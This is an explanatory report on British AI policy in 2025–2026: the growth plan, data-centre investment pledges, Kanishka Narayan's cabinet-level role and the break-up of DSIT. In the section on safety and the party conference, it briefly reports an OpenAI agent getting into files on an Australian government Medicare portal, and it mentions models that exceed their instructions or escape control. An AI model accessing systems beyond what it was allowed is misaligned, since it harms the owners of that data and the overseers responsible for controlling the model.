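# Andy Burnham's AI minister and the UK's AI growth policy in 2026

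## Britain's plan to grow through AI before July 2026

Since January 2025 the British government has tried to raise economic growth through artificial intelligence (AI). It has spent public money on computers for researchers, set up a fund for British AI companies, and offered help with planning and electricity to firms that want to build data centres. Keir Starmer's Labour government designed this policy, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran it. Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, abolished DSIT that month and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. Burnham also inherited a long list of investments that companies had announced, including Stargate UK, a flagship OpenAI project that had been on hold since April.

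### AI data centres

A data centre is a building full of computers that people use over a network. Most in Britain do general work, such as running databases and websites. An AI data centre does a narrower job much more intensively, and has different chips and far more powerful cooling.

The chips are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first designed to draw images. A GPU has thousands of small cores that calculate at the same time. In an evidence paper on computing capacity, the UK government (2025) compared an Nvidia GPU with 5,120 cores to a high-end conventional processor with 28. Running an AI model requires a vast number of simple calculations at once, which a GPU does much faster. "Compute" is the industry's word for the total capacity of these chips. Developers need it for training, when they build a model from data, and for inference, when the finished model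 answers questions. McKinsey, the consultancy that did DSIT's modelling, expected inference to grow from 16% of British compute demand in 2023 to well over half by 2035.

Companies describe the size of a site by its number of GPUs or by its power in megawatts (MW). The GPU count is a guide to how much work the site can do, but chips differ between generations and owners replace them. The megawatts show how much electricity the site needs, which in practice limits how many chips it can run. The UK government estimates that a gigawatt (1,000MW) runs about a million high-end GPUs, or one per kilowatt, so a 100MW site could run about 100,000. The government paper containing that estimate gives a price of up to £36,000 for one Nvidia H100, so the chips alone could cost £3.6bn. The quoted megawatts usually cover only the computers, and cooling can take up to 40% of a data centre's energy, so the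 site draws more from the grid than the quoted figure. Running at 100MW for an hour uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh), the unit in which large customers buy power.

Most of this work could happen abroad. Long-distance delays matter little for training in particular, and DSIT acknowledged in its evidence paper that Britain was a less attractive place to do it on operating costs alone. But there are other reasons to have sites at home. Hospitals and the armed forces may not want to send their data overseas, and some uses, such as self-driving cars, need an answer within milliseconds. A country that rents all its compute from abroad also risks losing access in a crisis or facing higher prices.

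Ministers also cite jobs and investment, but the evidence for these is weaker. The same officials warned that global cloud companies often bring in equipment and staff from elsewhere, which reduces the local gain. They also warned that a data centre in Britain could still leave sensitive information open to foreign access.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Within days of Labour's election victory in July 2024, the government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write a national AI plan. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published on 13 January, made 50 recommendations. Clifford wanted the state to secure the foundations of AI (compute, data, skilled people and workable regulation) and to push public services and private firms to use it. He also wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with British companies strong enough to profit from the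 technology and influence its development.

Clifford recommended expanding the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded machines for researchers and small companies, at least twentyfold by 2030, and ministers agreed. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), which DSIT published that July, set out an increase from 21 AI exaFLOPS to 420, at a cost of over £1bn. An exaFLOP here means a quintillion (a 1 followed by 18 zeros) calculations a second. Researchers were short of compute. When a team at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital built a model to detect disease from eye scans, they had to shrink the images from 1,000 pixels square to 128, partly because they did not have enough compute.

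Even a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity would leave the public share small. DSIT put the two main public machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, at under 0.01GW combined, and twenty times that would be under 0.2GW. In the roadmap, the UK government forecast that Britain would need at least 6GW of AI-capable capacity by 2030, against about 1.8GW of data centres of every kind in 2024. Private companies would have to build nearly all of the 6GW. People soon treated this forecast as a target, including the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, which judged in 2025 that Britain was unlikely to reach it at the current pace of construction. McKinsey also projected a shortfall in 2030, with about 3.3GW of supply without intervention and demand of between 5.1GW and 8.5GW. DSIT labelled those projections preliminary.

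Clifford proposed speeding up private building through AI Growth Zones, where developers get help with planning and power. Ministers also promised a new body to back British AI companies. This body became the Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500m.

Clifford used "sovereign" for compute that the public sector owns or allocates, which he expected to be the smallest part of the national total. He called privately owned machines in Britain "domestic". DSIT later used "sovereign" more loosely. In the roadmap, officials defined sovereignty as the ability to act independently where it matters, and wanted the zones to produce capacity that was in Britain and "strategically aligned with our national goals". A private data centre full of American chips, with an American customer, is domestic compute by Clifford's definition but may be sovereign by DSIT's. Much of the later argument over whether foreign-owned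 sites count as sovereign depends on which definition the speaker is using.

On the day of the launch, Starmer argued in the UK government's *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) that some countries would make AI breakthroughs and export them while others bought them in, and that Britain could not rely on luck to be among the exporters. He said the previous Conservative government had concentrated on safety and left the rest to the market. He promised faster planning decisions, quicker grid connections and "the political stability that business needs".

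The growth estimate behind the speech came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The UK government's press release *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) cited the IMF's estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year, and put the gain at up to £47bn a year on average over a decade. Both figures are upper limits that assume the country fully embraces AI. They also describe the benefit of using AI, which depends little on where the model runs. A solicitors' firm in Leeds gets much the same productivity gain from a model in Northumberland as from one in Norway, so the £47bn figure supports the plan's adoption measures far better than its data centre programme. To justify the data centres, ministers needed the arguments about security and resilience, or the direct value of the investment.

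Starmer said that the government would take forward all 50 recommendations. But in the UK government's formal response, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which has the same date and title as the plan, ministers only "partially" agreed to some, including one on visas for graduates of leading AI universities. They answered the recommendation on copyright with a consultation. DSIT took charge of delivery through a new AI Opportunities Unit, which reported to the technology secretary, at first Peter Kyle and by September 2025 Liz Kendall.

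In its one-year progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), the UK government counted 38 of the plan's 50 actions as met. This self-assessment included decisions as well as results. For example, the government counted creating the growth zones as an achievement once it had designated five of them, but the same report listed moving the zones "from designation to delivery" as work still to do.

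### The £31bn package of September 2025

The largest single announcement came with President Trump's state visit. In a press release on 16 September 2025, *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, the UK government put new technology investment at more than £31bn and broke the total down by company. Nolan (2025) gave the same total in dollars in *Big Tech companies pledge $42 billion in U.K. investments*.

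| Company | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22bn | AI infrastructure and running costs over four years, including a supercomputer at Loughton, Essex, with the British firm Nscale |
| Google | £5bn | Two years of capital spending, research and engineering, including its AI laboratory Google DeepMind and a data centre at Waltham Cross |
| CoreWeave | £1.5bn | Data centre capacity and operations, including a site in Scotland |
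| Salesforce | £1.4bn | Its UK business, through 2030 |
| AI Pathfinder | Over £1bn | Compute, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock | £500m | Data centres for businesses |
| Scale AI | £39m | A larger London headquarters |
| Nvidia | None given | 120,000 GPUs across Britain with partner companies; money for start-ups |
| OpenAI and Nscale | None given | Stargate UK, with Nvidia |

The listed sums come to about £31.4bn, and Microsoft accounts for 70% of that. Ministers credited the £31bn to American firms, but the total passes £31bn only with AI Pathfinder, which the release describes as UK-based. The total also covers more than new data centres. Google's figure includes research, and Salesforce's covers its general business in Britain. MVPro Media, a trade publication, reported that only half of Microsoft's money was capital spending.

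Nvidia's contribution is the hardest to establish. In *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, the defence think tank RUSI put it at £11bn, a figure missing from the government's list. With Microsoft's £22bn and Google's £5bn, that makes £38bn, so Nvidia's sum cannot have been an additional part of the £31bn. It probably overlaps with chips that other companies in the table planned to buy. The 120,000 GPUs, Nvidia's biggest deployment in Europe at the time, would need about 0.12GW at a kilowatt each, or 2% of the capacity that DSIT thought the country would need by 2030.

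Other large figures reported that week do not belong in the total. Amazon's £8bn and Oracle's $5bn were earlier commitments. Blackstone, the investment firm, projected £10bn for a campus in Northumberland that Starmer had already praised in his January speech. Anyone who adds up the government's successive investment announcements is likely to count some projects twice.

The government did not present any of the company pledges as binding. Ministers wrote that firms were "announcing" or "investing", and in one case that a firm "has committed", but they mentioned no penalty for a company that did not follow through. The wording was looser for Nscale, which would deploy "up to" 60,000 GPUs, and for Cobalt Park, a business park in the North East that was "expected to" host part of Stargate UK. Google's promise looked firmer than most because the company was already opening the Waltham Cross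 building.

The Tech Prosperity Deal is an agreement between the two governments, published on 18 September, though newspapers often used the name for the whole package. It covers cooperation on AI, nuclear power and quantum technology, according to *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), a briefing from techUK, the industry's trade body. Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, said in a written answer of 14 January 2026 that the memorandum creates no legal obligations and represents only a "political and policy-level understanding". The answer appears in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026). If a company withdrew, ministers could not use the deal to enforce its commitments.

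### From Starmer to Burnham

Labour did badly in the local elections of May 2026, and Starmer announced on 22 June that he would resign. Burnham, until then mayor of Greater Manchester, had won a seat in Parliament four days earlier. He became Labour leader on 17 July and prime minister on Monday 20 July. Some accounts give 21 July, but Frayer (2026), in *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister*, and Schumacher (2026), in *UK*, both reported on the day itself that the King had invited him to form a government that Monday. In LabourList's *Circuit breaker for Britain* (2026), Burnham calls himself the seventh prime minister since 2016, a turnover at odds with the stability that Starmer had offered investors.

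In his first speech as prime minister, Burnham promised cost-of-living measures from the next day and a ten-year plan later in the year, according to AJ Bell's *Burnham calls for 'national sense of unity' in first PM speech*. He also pledged to end rough sleeping and move power out of Westminster. Markson (2026), in *New PM Andy Burnham pledges to 'put life's essentials back'*, also reported that he promised to use public procurement to "reindustrialise Britain".

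Parts of this fitted the policy he had inherited. Clifford had urged the government to use its buying power to build up British AI companies, and most of the growth zones were in Wales, Scotland and the North East, far from Westminster.

### Main events, January 2025 to July 2026

- **13 January 2025:** The government publishes the AI Opportunities Action Plan and adopts the twentyfold target for public compute.
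- **July 2025:** DSIT publishes the Compute Roadmap. The Isambard-AI supercomputer opens in Bristol.
- **16 September 2025:** Ministers announce the £31bn package, including Stargate UK.
- **18 September 2025:** The British and American governments publish the Technology Prosperity Deal.
- **January 2026:** Narayan confirms that the deal is not legally binding. The government counts 38 of the plan's 50 actions as met.
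- **April 2026:** OpenAI pauses Stargate UK.
- **22 June 2026:** Starmer announces his resignation.
- **20 July 2026:** Burnham becomes prime minister. Before the end of the month he abolishes DSIT and gives Narayan a seat at the cabinet table.

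## Kanishka Narayan and the post of AI minister

Burnham appointed Narayan on 20 July 2026, his first day as prime minister. The official list, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), names Narayan as minister of state for artificial intelligence, jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), and says he "will attend Cabinet". Narayan had been the junior minister for AI and online safety at DSIT since September 2025, two ranks below Liz Kendall, the technology secretary. Kendall and her predecessor, Peter Kyle, had run the AI plan as cabinet ministers. Both are among the 35 ministers listed as leaving the government, which left Narayan as the most prominent remaining minister who had worked on the plan.

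### Career before the appointment

Narayan, 36, is the Labour MP for the Vale of Glamorgan, on the coast west of Cardiff. He moved to Wales from Bihar, in India, as a child. Eastern Eye's *Britain must shape AI future, not rely on others, says Kanishka Narayan*, which draws on his interview with The Sunday Times, gives his age then as eight, while Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* gives it as 12. His parents had been lawyers in India and took lower-paid jobs in Cardiff before rebuilding their careers. Narayan went to Cathays High School, won a full bursary to Eton, and then studied at Oxford and Stanford.

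Before entering Parliament, Narayan advised ministers in three departments, then joined the investment bank Lazard, where his clients included governments and technology start-ups. He then moved into venture capital, first at Atomico and later as head of European operations at Clocktower Ventures, and also served as Labour's head of technology policy. He won his seat in July 2024 by 4,216 votes and became the first MP from an ethnic minority to represent a Welsh constituency. Dods Political Intelligence sees his background as part of the reason for his interest in helping AI companies grow and getting other businesses to use their products.

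His many duties as a junior minister included semiconductors, online safety, the Intellectual Property Office and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Some critics thought he had too many, according to Sifted's *Kanishka Narayan named UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026). Others doubted that a junior minister could do much. Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI*, a profile from the time of his junior appointment, noted that Kendall had overall responsibility and that Narayan's predecessor, Feryal Clark, had made little impression on AI policy.

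It is hard to say how much of that year's policy was Narayan's own. He announced new computing capacity, money for university AI laboratories and support for British AI companies, but most of this came from the plan Clifford had written before Narayan joined the government. Kendall led on the best-known online safety measure, a ban on social media for under-16s.

### Why Burnham gave him a seat

Narayan's explanation for the promotion changed between July and October. At first he called Burnham's request "a sign of his deep commitment to AI's importance" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). IT Pro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* includes a longer extract from his post on X, in which he hoped for "a reindustrialised Britain", stronger national security and better public services, and accepted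 that people were right to worry about jobs and the speed of change.

On 24 July the government announced an AI Taskforce, led by Narayan, in the press release *AI to power change at the heart of government*. In the release, Narayan said that AI was now at the cabinet table so that Britain could "reindustrialise with AI, secure our country, and support our public services", and Burnham talked about a new industrial revolution and "good growth in every postcode".

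By the autumn Narayan was putting safety first. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, he said that the public was right to expect the government to take the risks of AI seriously, and that the government's first responsibility was to keep the country safe. He said the prime minister had given him the seat for that reason.

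The two accounts overlap, since he mentioned security in July and the potential of AI in October. But the July statements are the better guide to what the prime minister had in mind, because they date from the week of the decision and include Burnham's own words. The October account probably has more to do with the series of incidents and warnings that had pushed AI risk up the political agenda since July.

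### What attending cabinet allows him to do

The full members of the cabinet are the prime minister, the chancellor, the secretaries of state who head departments, and a few others such as the leaders of the two Houses of Parliament. Narayan is one of five junior ministers who attend without being members, according to *Cabinet*, a guide by the think tank Institute for Government. These ministers can join the discussion, but the secretary of state in their department keeps formal responsibility for decisions. Most of them earn less than full members and sit furthest from the prime minister.

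Narayan answers to the heads of two departments. Jonathan Reynolds is the secretary of state at DBIST, and Louise Haigh, whom Burnham also made first secretary of state, runs the Cabinet Office.

| | Secretary of state | Narayan |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | Full member | Attends at the prime minister's invitation |
| Money | Controls the department's spending | Can argue for money, but Reynolds and Haigh control the budgets |
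| Staff | Leads the department and sets its priorities | Directs work on AI within the powers that his two superiors delegate |
| Legislation | Answers for the department's bills | Can guide a bill through the Commons on the department's behalf |

If Narayan wanted to put more money into British AI start-ups, he could make the case at the weekly cabinet meeting with the chancellor present, which he could not have done a year earlier. He would still need Reynolds to find the money in DBIST's budget or the Treasury to enlarge it. Kendall, as technology secretary, could have moved money within her own department.

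Full cabinet members can also have less influence than their title suggests. The Institute for Government reports a general view that the cabinet mostly approves what a few senior ministers have already settled, and ministers take many other decisions by letter, without meeting. If that is right, Narayan's influence will depend heavily on whether Burnham listens to him in private. Still, prime ministers use invitations to attend cabinet to show what they care about. The Institute for Government's *Government ministers* gives the example of Rishi Sunak, who invited his minister for illegal migration, and Burnham has done the same for housing.

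The joint post could help or hinder Narayan. Jo Swinson, who once worked across two departments, told the think tank that the arrangement helped in "preventing the silo mentality". Damian Green, who answered to both the home secretary and the justice secretary, remembered trying to please two bosses with different agendas. According to Narayan's official page, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, his DBIST brief covers the growth zones and support for British companies, while his Cabinet Office brief covers AI strategy, AISI and the use of AI in public services.

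Under Starmer, AI was the responsibility of a full member of the cabinet with a department and a budget, though she also had to deal with science, digital government and online safety. Under Burnham, the AI minister works on little else but has no department or budget. Dods Political Intelligence reported that Tom Skinner, a former special adviser, thought this could leave the AI minister as a "first mate" to a secretary of state, when the job needed a "captain".

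### Whether he is the first AI minister

Several headlines in July called Narayan Britain's first AI minister. He was not even the first in his own party. The encyclopedia entry *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Online Safety* lists three earlier versions of the job:

- **March 2023 to July 2024:** Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, was minister for AI and intellectual property.
- **July 2024 to September 2025:** Feryal Clark was minister for AI and digital government.
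- **September 2025 to July 2026:** Narayan himself was minister for AI and online safety.

Journalists used the short title "AI minister" well before Burnham took office. UKTN's *UK AI minister blasts Tories for tech fear mongering* (2025), for example, was about Clark.

In July 2026, the post's title covered only AI for the first time, its holder was a minister of state, one rank higher than before, and he was the first to attend cabinet. The description "first AI minister to attend cabinet" is therefore accurate. The University of Salford's *Expert comment* (2026) calls him the "first dedicated AI minister", which is fair if "dedicated" means that AI is his only subject.

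Claims about other countries need more care. Koopman (2026), in *'Fantastic news' as Burnham brings Britain's AI minister into Cabinet*, wrote that Britain was the first country in Europe with a dedicated cabinet-level AI minister. The law firm Akin Gump, in *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026), had Britain following France and Canada. (The firm also called Narayan a professor of AI and public policy, which is the title of Richard Whittle, the Salford academic who commented on the appointment.)

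France created its post in September 2024, when Clara Chappaz became secretary of state for AI and digital affairs, a junior rank under the minister for higher education. In May 2025, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made Evan Solomon minister of AI and digital innovation and a full member of the cabinet. Narayan's brief is narrower than Chappaz's or Solomon's was on appointment. His rank is closer to Chappaz's than to Solomon's, so Koopman's claim holds only if "cabinet-level" includes a minister invited to attend cabinet but excludes a French junior minister.

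### First reactions

Clifford told Koopman that Narayan's appointment was "fantastic" and that he had brought "great energy and clarity" to the job. Ben Johnson, a former adviser at DSIT, welcomed Narayan's seat and the decision to keep him on, and Jakob Foerster, an AI researcher at Meta, called the appointment "fantastic news for the UK". Clifford and Johnson had worked on the policy that Narayan was now to continue, so their approval is better evidence of support for continuity than for the new structure.

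Some of the relief had to do with DSIT's abolition, which many in the industry disliked. One industry figure quoted by Dods Political Intelligence credited Narayan's promotion with helping to avert a wider "revolt". In *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham's government formation*, the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the message mixed because his attendance suggested that AI was a strategic priority, while abolishing the department ran somewhat against that.

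Intellectual property was in Camrose's title and in Narayan's junior brief, but it is absent from the list of duties on Narayan's official page. World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister* reported that the omission had prompted new calls for stronger representation of the subject in government. The omission matters because one of the main disputes in British AI policy is over copyright, and the AI minister no longer has formal charge of the office that deals with it.

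In *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*, Computer Weekly interpreted the appointment as a sign that the government would focus on who owns British technology. Narayan's later remarks on growth partly support this interpretation.

### Growth, investment and data centres

Shortly before the reshuffle, Narayan told Koopman that nations pull ahead by mastering "the defining currency of their age", which he said was now AI. He thought Britain should back companies in fields where it is already strong, rather than copy Silicon Valley, so that other countries come to depend on it for something.

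In the Sunday Times interview after his appointment, he said that "over the last 15 years, we basically sat out the tech revolution." He blamed low investment in technology for leaving Britain less productive and more dependent on the United States. One remedy was the £500m Sovereign AI Fund, which he said was meant to let Britain use global technology "on your terms" without trying to make everything itself.

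Narayan argued for data centres more on grounds of security than jobs. He said the public wanted strong defence and Britain needed "a sovereign level of data centre capacity". Eastern Eye contrasted this with relying entirely on foreign-owned facilities. If that is a fair paraphrase, Narayan was using "sovereign" more strictly than DSIT had, which was willing to count foreign-owned sites that served national goals. His definition would also exclude much of the £31bn package from September 2025. He gave no figure for how much capacity would be enough, so nobody could yet judge whether the government had reached it.

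Narayan said "people are right to be worried" about jobs, and he declined to promise an easy transition. He gave the hopeful example of a young hairdresser in Newcastle. Software from Sage, a British company, identified her skill with customers, and she went on to a better-paid apprenticeship in AI procurement. This single case shows that AI can help match people to jobs, but it is little evidence of how many jobs there will be.

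### Safety and the party conference

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the American AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The same month Australian officials learned that in June an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, had got into files on a government Medicare portal. At Labour's annual conference in Liverpool at the end of September, journalists asked Narayan almost entirely about these two events.

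Narayan gave his fullest answer in an interview with Ahmed (2026), *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*. He said that governments had to take such warnings seriously when they came from people inside the laboratories. He called testing models "good but clearly insufficient" and said countries also had to "harden and build" their defences. The remark is notable because testing is what AISI does and what Britain is best known for.

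He then ranked the risks, putting cyber attacks first, the spread of tools that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons second, and models that go beyond their instructions third. He was much less persuaded that AI might end humanity, saying that the "logical loops" one had to jump through to reach that conclusion were "quite significant and severe". He took Coxon's warning seriously as a reason for precautions but rejected, or at least heavily discounted, its main claim.

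He was more dismissive a few days later. On 1 October, PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported his view that the government had to find a middle ground between "boomerism", or uncritical enthusiasm for AI, and "doomerism", the expectation of catastrophe. Clark had made much the same complaint about doomerism in March 2025, when she accused the Conservatives of dwelling on "doomsday scenarios", so this has been a fairly steady Labour position.

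At the conference, Narayan rejected campaigners' calls for a law against building superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human abilities and might escape human control. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright rules made it illegal to develop a leading language model there.

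Neither reason is a good substitute for a law. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law", because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit but is not forbidden to do so. The infrastructure argument is weaker still. Narayan is responsible for the AI Growth Zones, which are meant to supply the electricity and buildings that he said Britain lacked. If his growth policy works, this protection disappears. Even if it fails, British people would still be exposed to systems that companies build elsewhere. Narayan made that point two weeks later, when he said that the open distribution of capable models made it "impossible to be an isolated island".

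### The Imperial College speech

The speech of 12 October was his most considered statement on safety. He began by saying that laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed the first four inspectors to enforce them. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, and gave AISI, with its more than a hundred technical specialists, as a modern example. His account also supports legislation, because the inspectors had laws to enforce.

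He called the safety of the British public his "non-negotiable priority" and promised to "legislate wherever necessary." "Wherever necessary" leaves the government to decide when legislation is needed, so the promise is compatible with Narayan's view at the conference a fortnight earlier that there was no need for a bill on superintelligence. The legislation connected with the announcement was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords.

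*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) lists the measures that came with the speech. The government would expand two pilot schemes in which officials had used advanced AI models to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government computer systems. It would also look at stronger legal protections and at ways to identify serious AI incidents and near misses. The pilots are the most solid of these measures because they have already produced results, while the others were still being studied and prepared.

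Even so, Narayan thought a breach of British cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable". *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that he told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This was a request, because Britain had no law specific to the most advanced models with which to enforce it.

Narayan said Burnham had made AI a central focus of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. AISI would help to shape technical standards and publish its first list of priorities that afternoon. Burnham had already promised a "new global code" at the party conference, and he hoped to broker an international agreement, according to Stan (2026) in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*.

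The White House is a serious obstacle. It had reportedly told G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules, and President Trump argued that slowing American labs would help China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) judged in December that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against a loss of control over AI, but only with the support of the United States and China. A junior minister, or even a prime minister, has limited means of securing that support.

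### How he divides his attention

Narayan's public statements suggest that he usually works on growth and turned to safety when events required it, though such statements are an imperfect guide to how a minister spends his time. He talked mainly about industry, public services and British companies in July, then mainly about defence against AI in late September and October, after Coxon's resignation and the news from Australia.

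His official duties also focus more on AI growth than on safety. Of the 14 items on his page, only AISI is plainly about safety, though "AI policy" and "AI strategy" can include it. Most of the others concern building AI or getting people to use it. In July, Burnham also moved online safety from Narayan's brief to Lisa Nandy's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. At Imperial College, Narayan cited two achievements in protecting the public, the ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent and the social media ban for under-16s. Both were part of the online safety work he no longer oversees.

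Narayan seems to regard the two aims as compatible. He argues that people will accept AI at work and in public services only if they trust it, and that a country with its own companies and data centres has more say over how the technology develops. This argument works well enough for cyber security, where the same models can find weaknesses and help to fix them. It is less convincing for the most powerful systems, where a government might have to choose between attracting a developer and restricting it, and Narayan has so far avoided saying which he would do.

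By December he was promoting British companies again. On the 3rd, as he arrived in India for a five-day visit to Mumbai and Delhi, the government announced four pilot projects in which British AI firms would try out their products with Indian ones. The Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026) gave no value for the projects, and they look small beside the data centre deals of 2025. Three address ordinary business problems, such as cutting operating costs at regulated companies or finding money that a firm has earned but failed to collect. The fourth exports British work on AI safety, with Disseqt AI and the Indian financial firm CRED working together on ways to test and monitor AI agents.

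## The break-up of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology

Narayan answers to two secretaries of state because Burnham divided DSIT's work on AI between their departments. A third department took the government's own digital service, including a team that builds AI tools for public services. Burnham announced the break-up within a day of becoming prime minister, but ministers took another seven weeks to tell Parliament in detail which department would do what. Even then, they had not assigned all of DSIT's work.

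### DSIT from 2023 to 2026

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, created DSIT on 7 February 2023. He combined science and innovation from the business department with digital policy from the culture department, DCMS. DSIT (2026) set out this history in a statement of its responsibilities on 14 July, six days before Burnham took office.

The department kept growing under Labour. In July 2024 it took over the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website and other shared online services, from the Cabinet Office. The team responsible for the cyber security of public services followed in June 2025. DSIT recorded in its last annual report that it had absorbed Building Digital UK, the body that extends fast broadband, in November 2025, and would absorb the UK Space Agency from April 2026. Some officials had therefore only just moved when Burnham announced that they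 would move again. Cyber security, for example, went from the Cabinet Office to DSIT and then to DCMS in little more than a year.

By then DSIT ran nearly every part of AI policy. It had set up the Sovereign AI Unit and designated the first AI Growth Zones. It also paid for public supercomputers and housed AISI. A company that wanted to build a data centre, seek public investment and have a model tested could deal with one department for all three.

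It is not clear who first proposed abolishing DSIT. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* cites people familiar with the discussions, who said that the idea came from inside the Cabinet Office and that Burnham's team then approved it. Number 10 and DSIT declined to comment. If the report is right, the idea came from a department that gained from it, although the Cabinet Office also gave up several functions in the same reorganisation.

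### Where the AI work went

The UK government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, reassigned only some of DSIT's responsibilities. AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, and GDS went to DCMS. Science and innovation went to the enlarged business department, DBIST. (Officials changed its abbreviation to BIST on 27 July, but both are in use.) The fact sheet did not mention the Sovereign AI Unit, the growth zones, compute, copyright or the government's AI incubator, so most of the growth policy had not been publicly assigned to a department.

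Haigh, Reynolds and Lisa Nandy, the secretary of state at DCMS, gave most of the missing details in a joint letter to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 September. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that Reynolds would be responsible for AI growth, investment and infrastructure, along with semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics.

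| Function | Old home | New home | Secretary of state | Narayan's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | DSIT | Cabinet Office | Haigh | Directs |
| AI adoption in the public sector | DSIT | Cabinet Office | Haigh | Shares, because GDS is in DCMS |
| AI incubator (i.AI) | DSIT, within GDS | DCMS, within GDS | Nandy | None |
| Government Digital Service | DSIT | DCMS | Nandy | None |
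| Sovereign AI Unit | DSIT | DBIST | Reynolds | Directs |
| AI Growth Zones | DSIT | DBIST | Reynolds | Directs |
| Compute | DSIT | DBIST | Reynolds | Directs |
| Copyright | DSIT, through the Intellectual Property Office | Not given in the fact sheet | Not given in the fact sheet | No formal charge |

"Directs" here means that Narayan runs the work from day to day under the secretary of state. The government has stated where AISI, GDS and AI adoption belong, and Narayan's official duties include the growth zones. The rows for the Sovereign AI Unit and compute are less certain, because they are inferred from Reynolds's responsibility for AI investment and infrastructure and from Narayan's duty to support British AI companies.

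The entry for the incubator is based on Heloise Dunlop's comment piece for the Institute for Government, *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. Dunlop points out that an earlier reorganisation had already put i.AI inside GDS, so i.AI goes wherever GDS goes.

Responsibility for AI strategy is less clear than for anything in the table. The AI Taskforce is supposed to drive the strategy from the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Number 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office. In July the government said Narayan would lead the taskforce. By September, according to Koopman, the chair was Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. Ministers may have replaced Narayan, or they may always have intended him to be the minister responsible while Vallance ran the meetings. In either case, Narayan shares responsibility for the strategy.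 The prime minister is also due to have a personal adviser on AI, and another new body, the AI Economics Institute, belongs jointly to his office and the Treasury.

Several early press reports were wrong or incomplete. On 21 July, Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) still treated the future home of GDS as undecided. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* described Ian Murray as the head of DCMS, but he is a minister of state under Nandy, responsible for digital matters. It also placed Narayan only in the Cabinet Office. Some reports put AISI in the Cabinet Office and others in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, but the two overlap so much that the difference is mostly in name.

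### The effect on Narayan's job

The division suits Narayan best on data centres and investment. The growth zones, public compute and the Sovereign AI Unit all seem to be in DBIST, where he is the minister responsible for them. He can arrange for a company backed by the Sovereign AI Unit to get time on a public supercomputer without involving another department, provided that Reynolds agrees.

DBIST also gained the Investment Security Unit from the Cabinet Office. The unit examines takeovers and other investments for risks to national security. If a foreign company wanted to buy a promising British AI developer, the department trying to attract foreign investment would now also house the officials who advise on whether to block the sale. This could make decisions quicker and better informed, but it could also put pressure on the unit to approve deals that other parts of the department want.

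The division of responsibilities is more awkward for public services. The Cabinet Office leads on getting civil servants to use AI, but DCMS has the job of modernising public services through GDS. If Narayan wanted every department to use an AI tool to sort letters from the public, he could set that as policy and Haigh could press her colleagues to comply. The i.AI engineers who might build the tool and the people who run the government's shared digital services would answer to Nandy. She might well agree to help, but she has her own priorities for those teams and Narayan can't overrule her.

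Nandy's department has other powers that affect AI companies. Koopman lists cyber security, digital skills, broadband and general oversight of the technology sector, and was told that Nandy would also be responsible for the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. A developer that trains a model on personal data would therefore deal with a regulator under DCMS, while DBIST promotes the developer's growth and the Cabinet Office houses the institute that might test its product.

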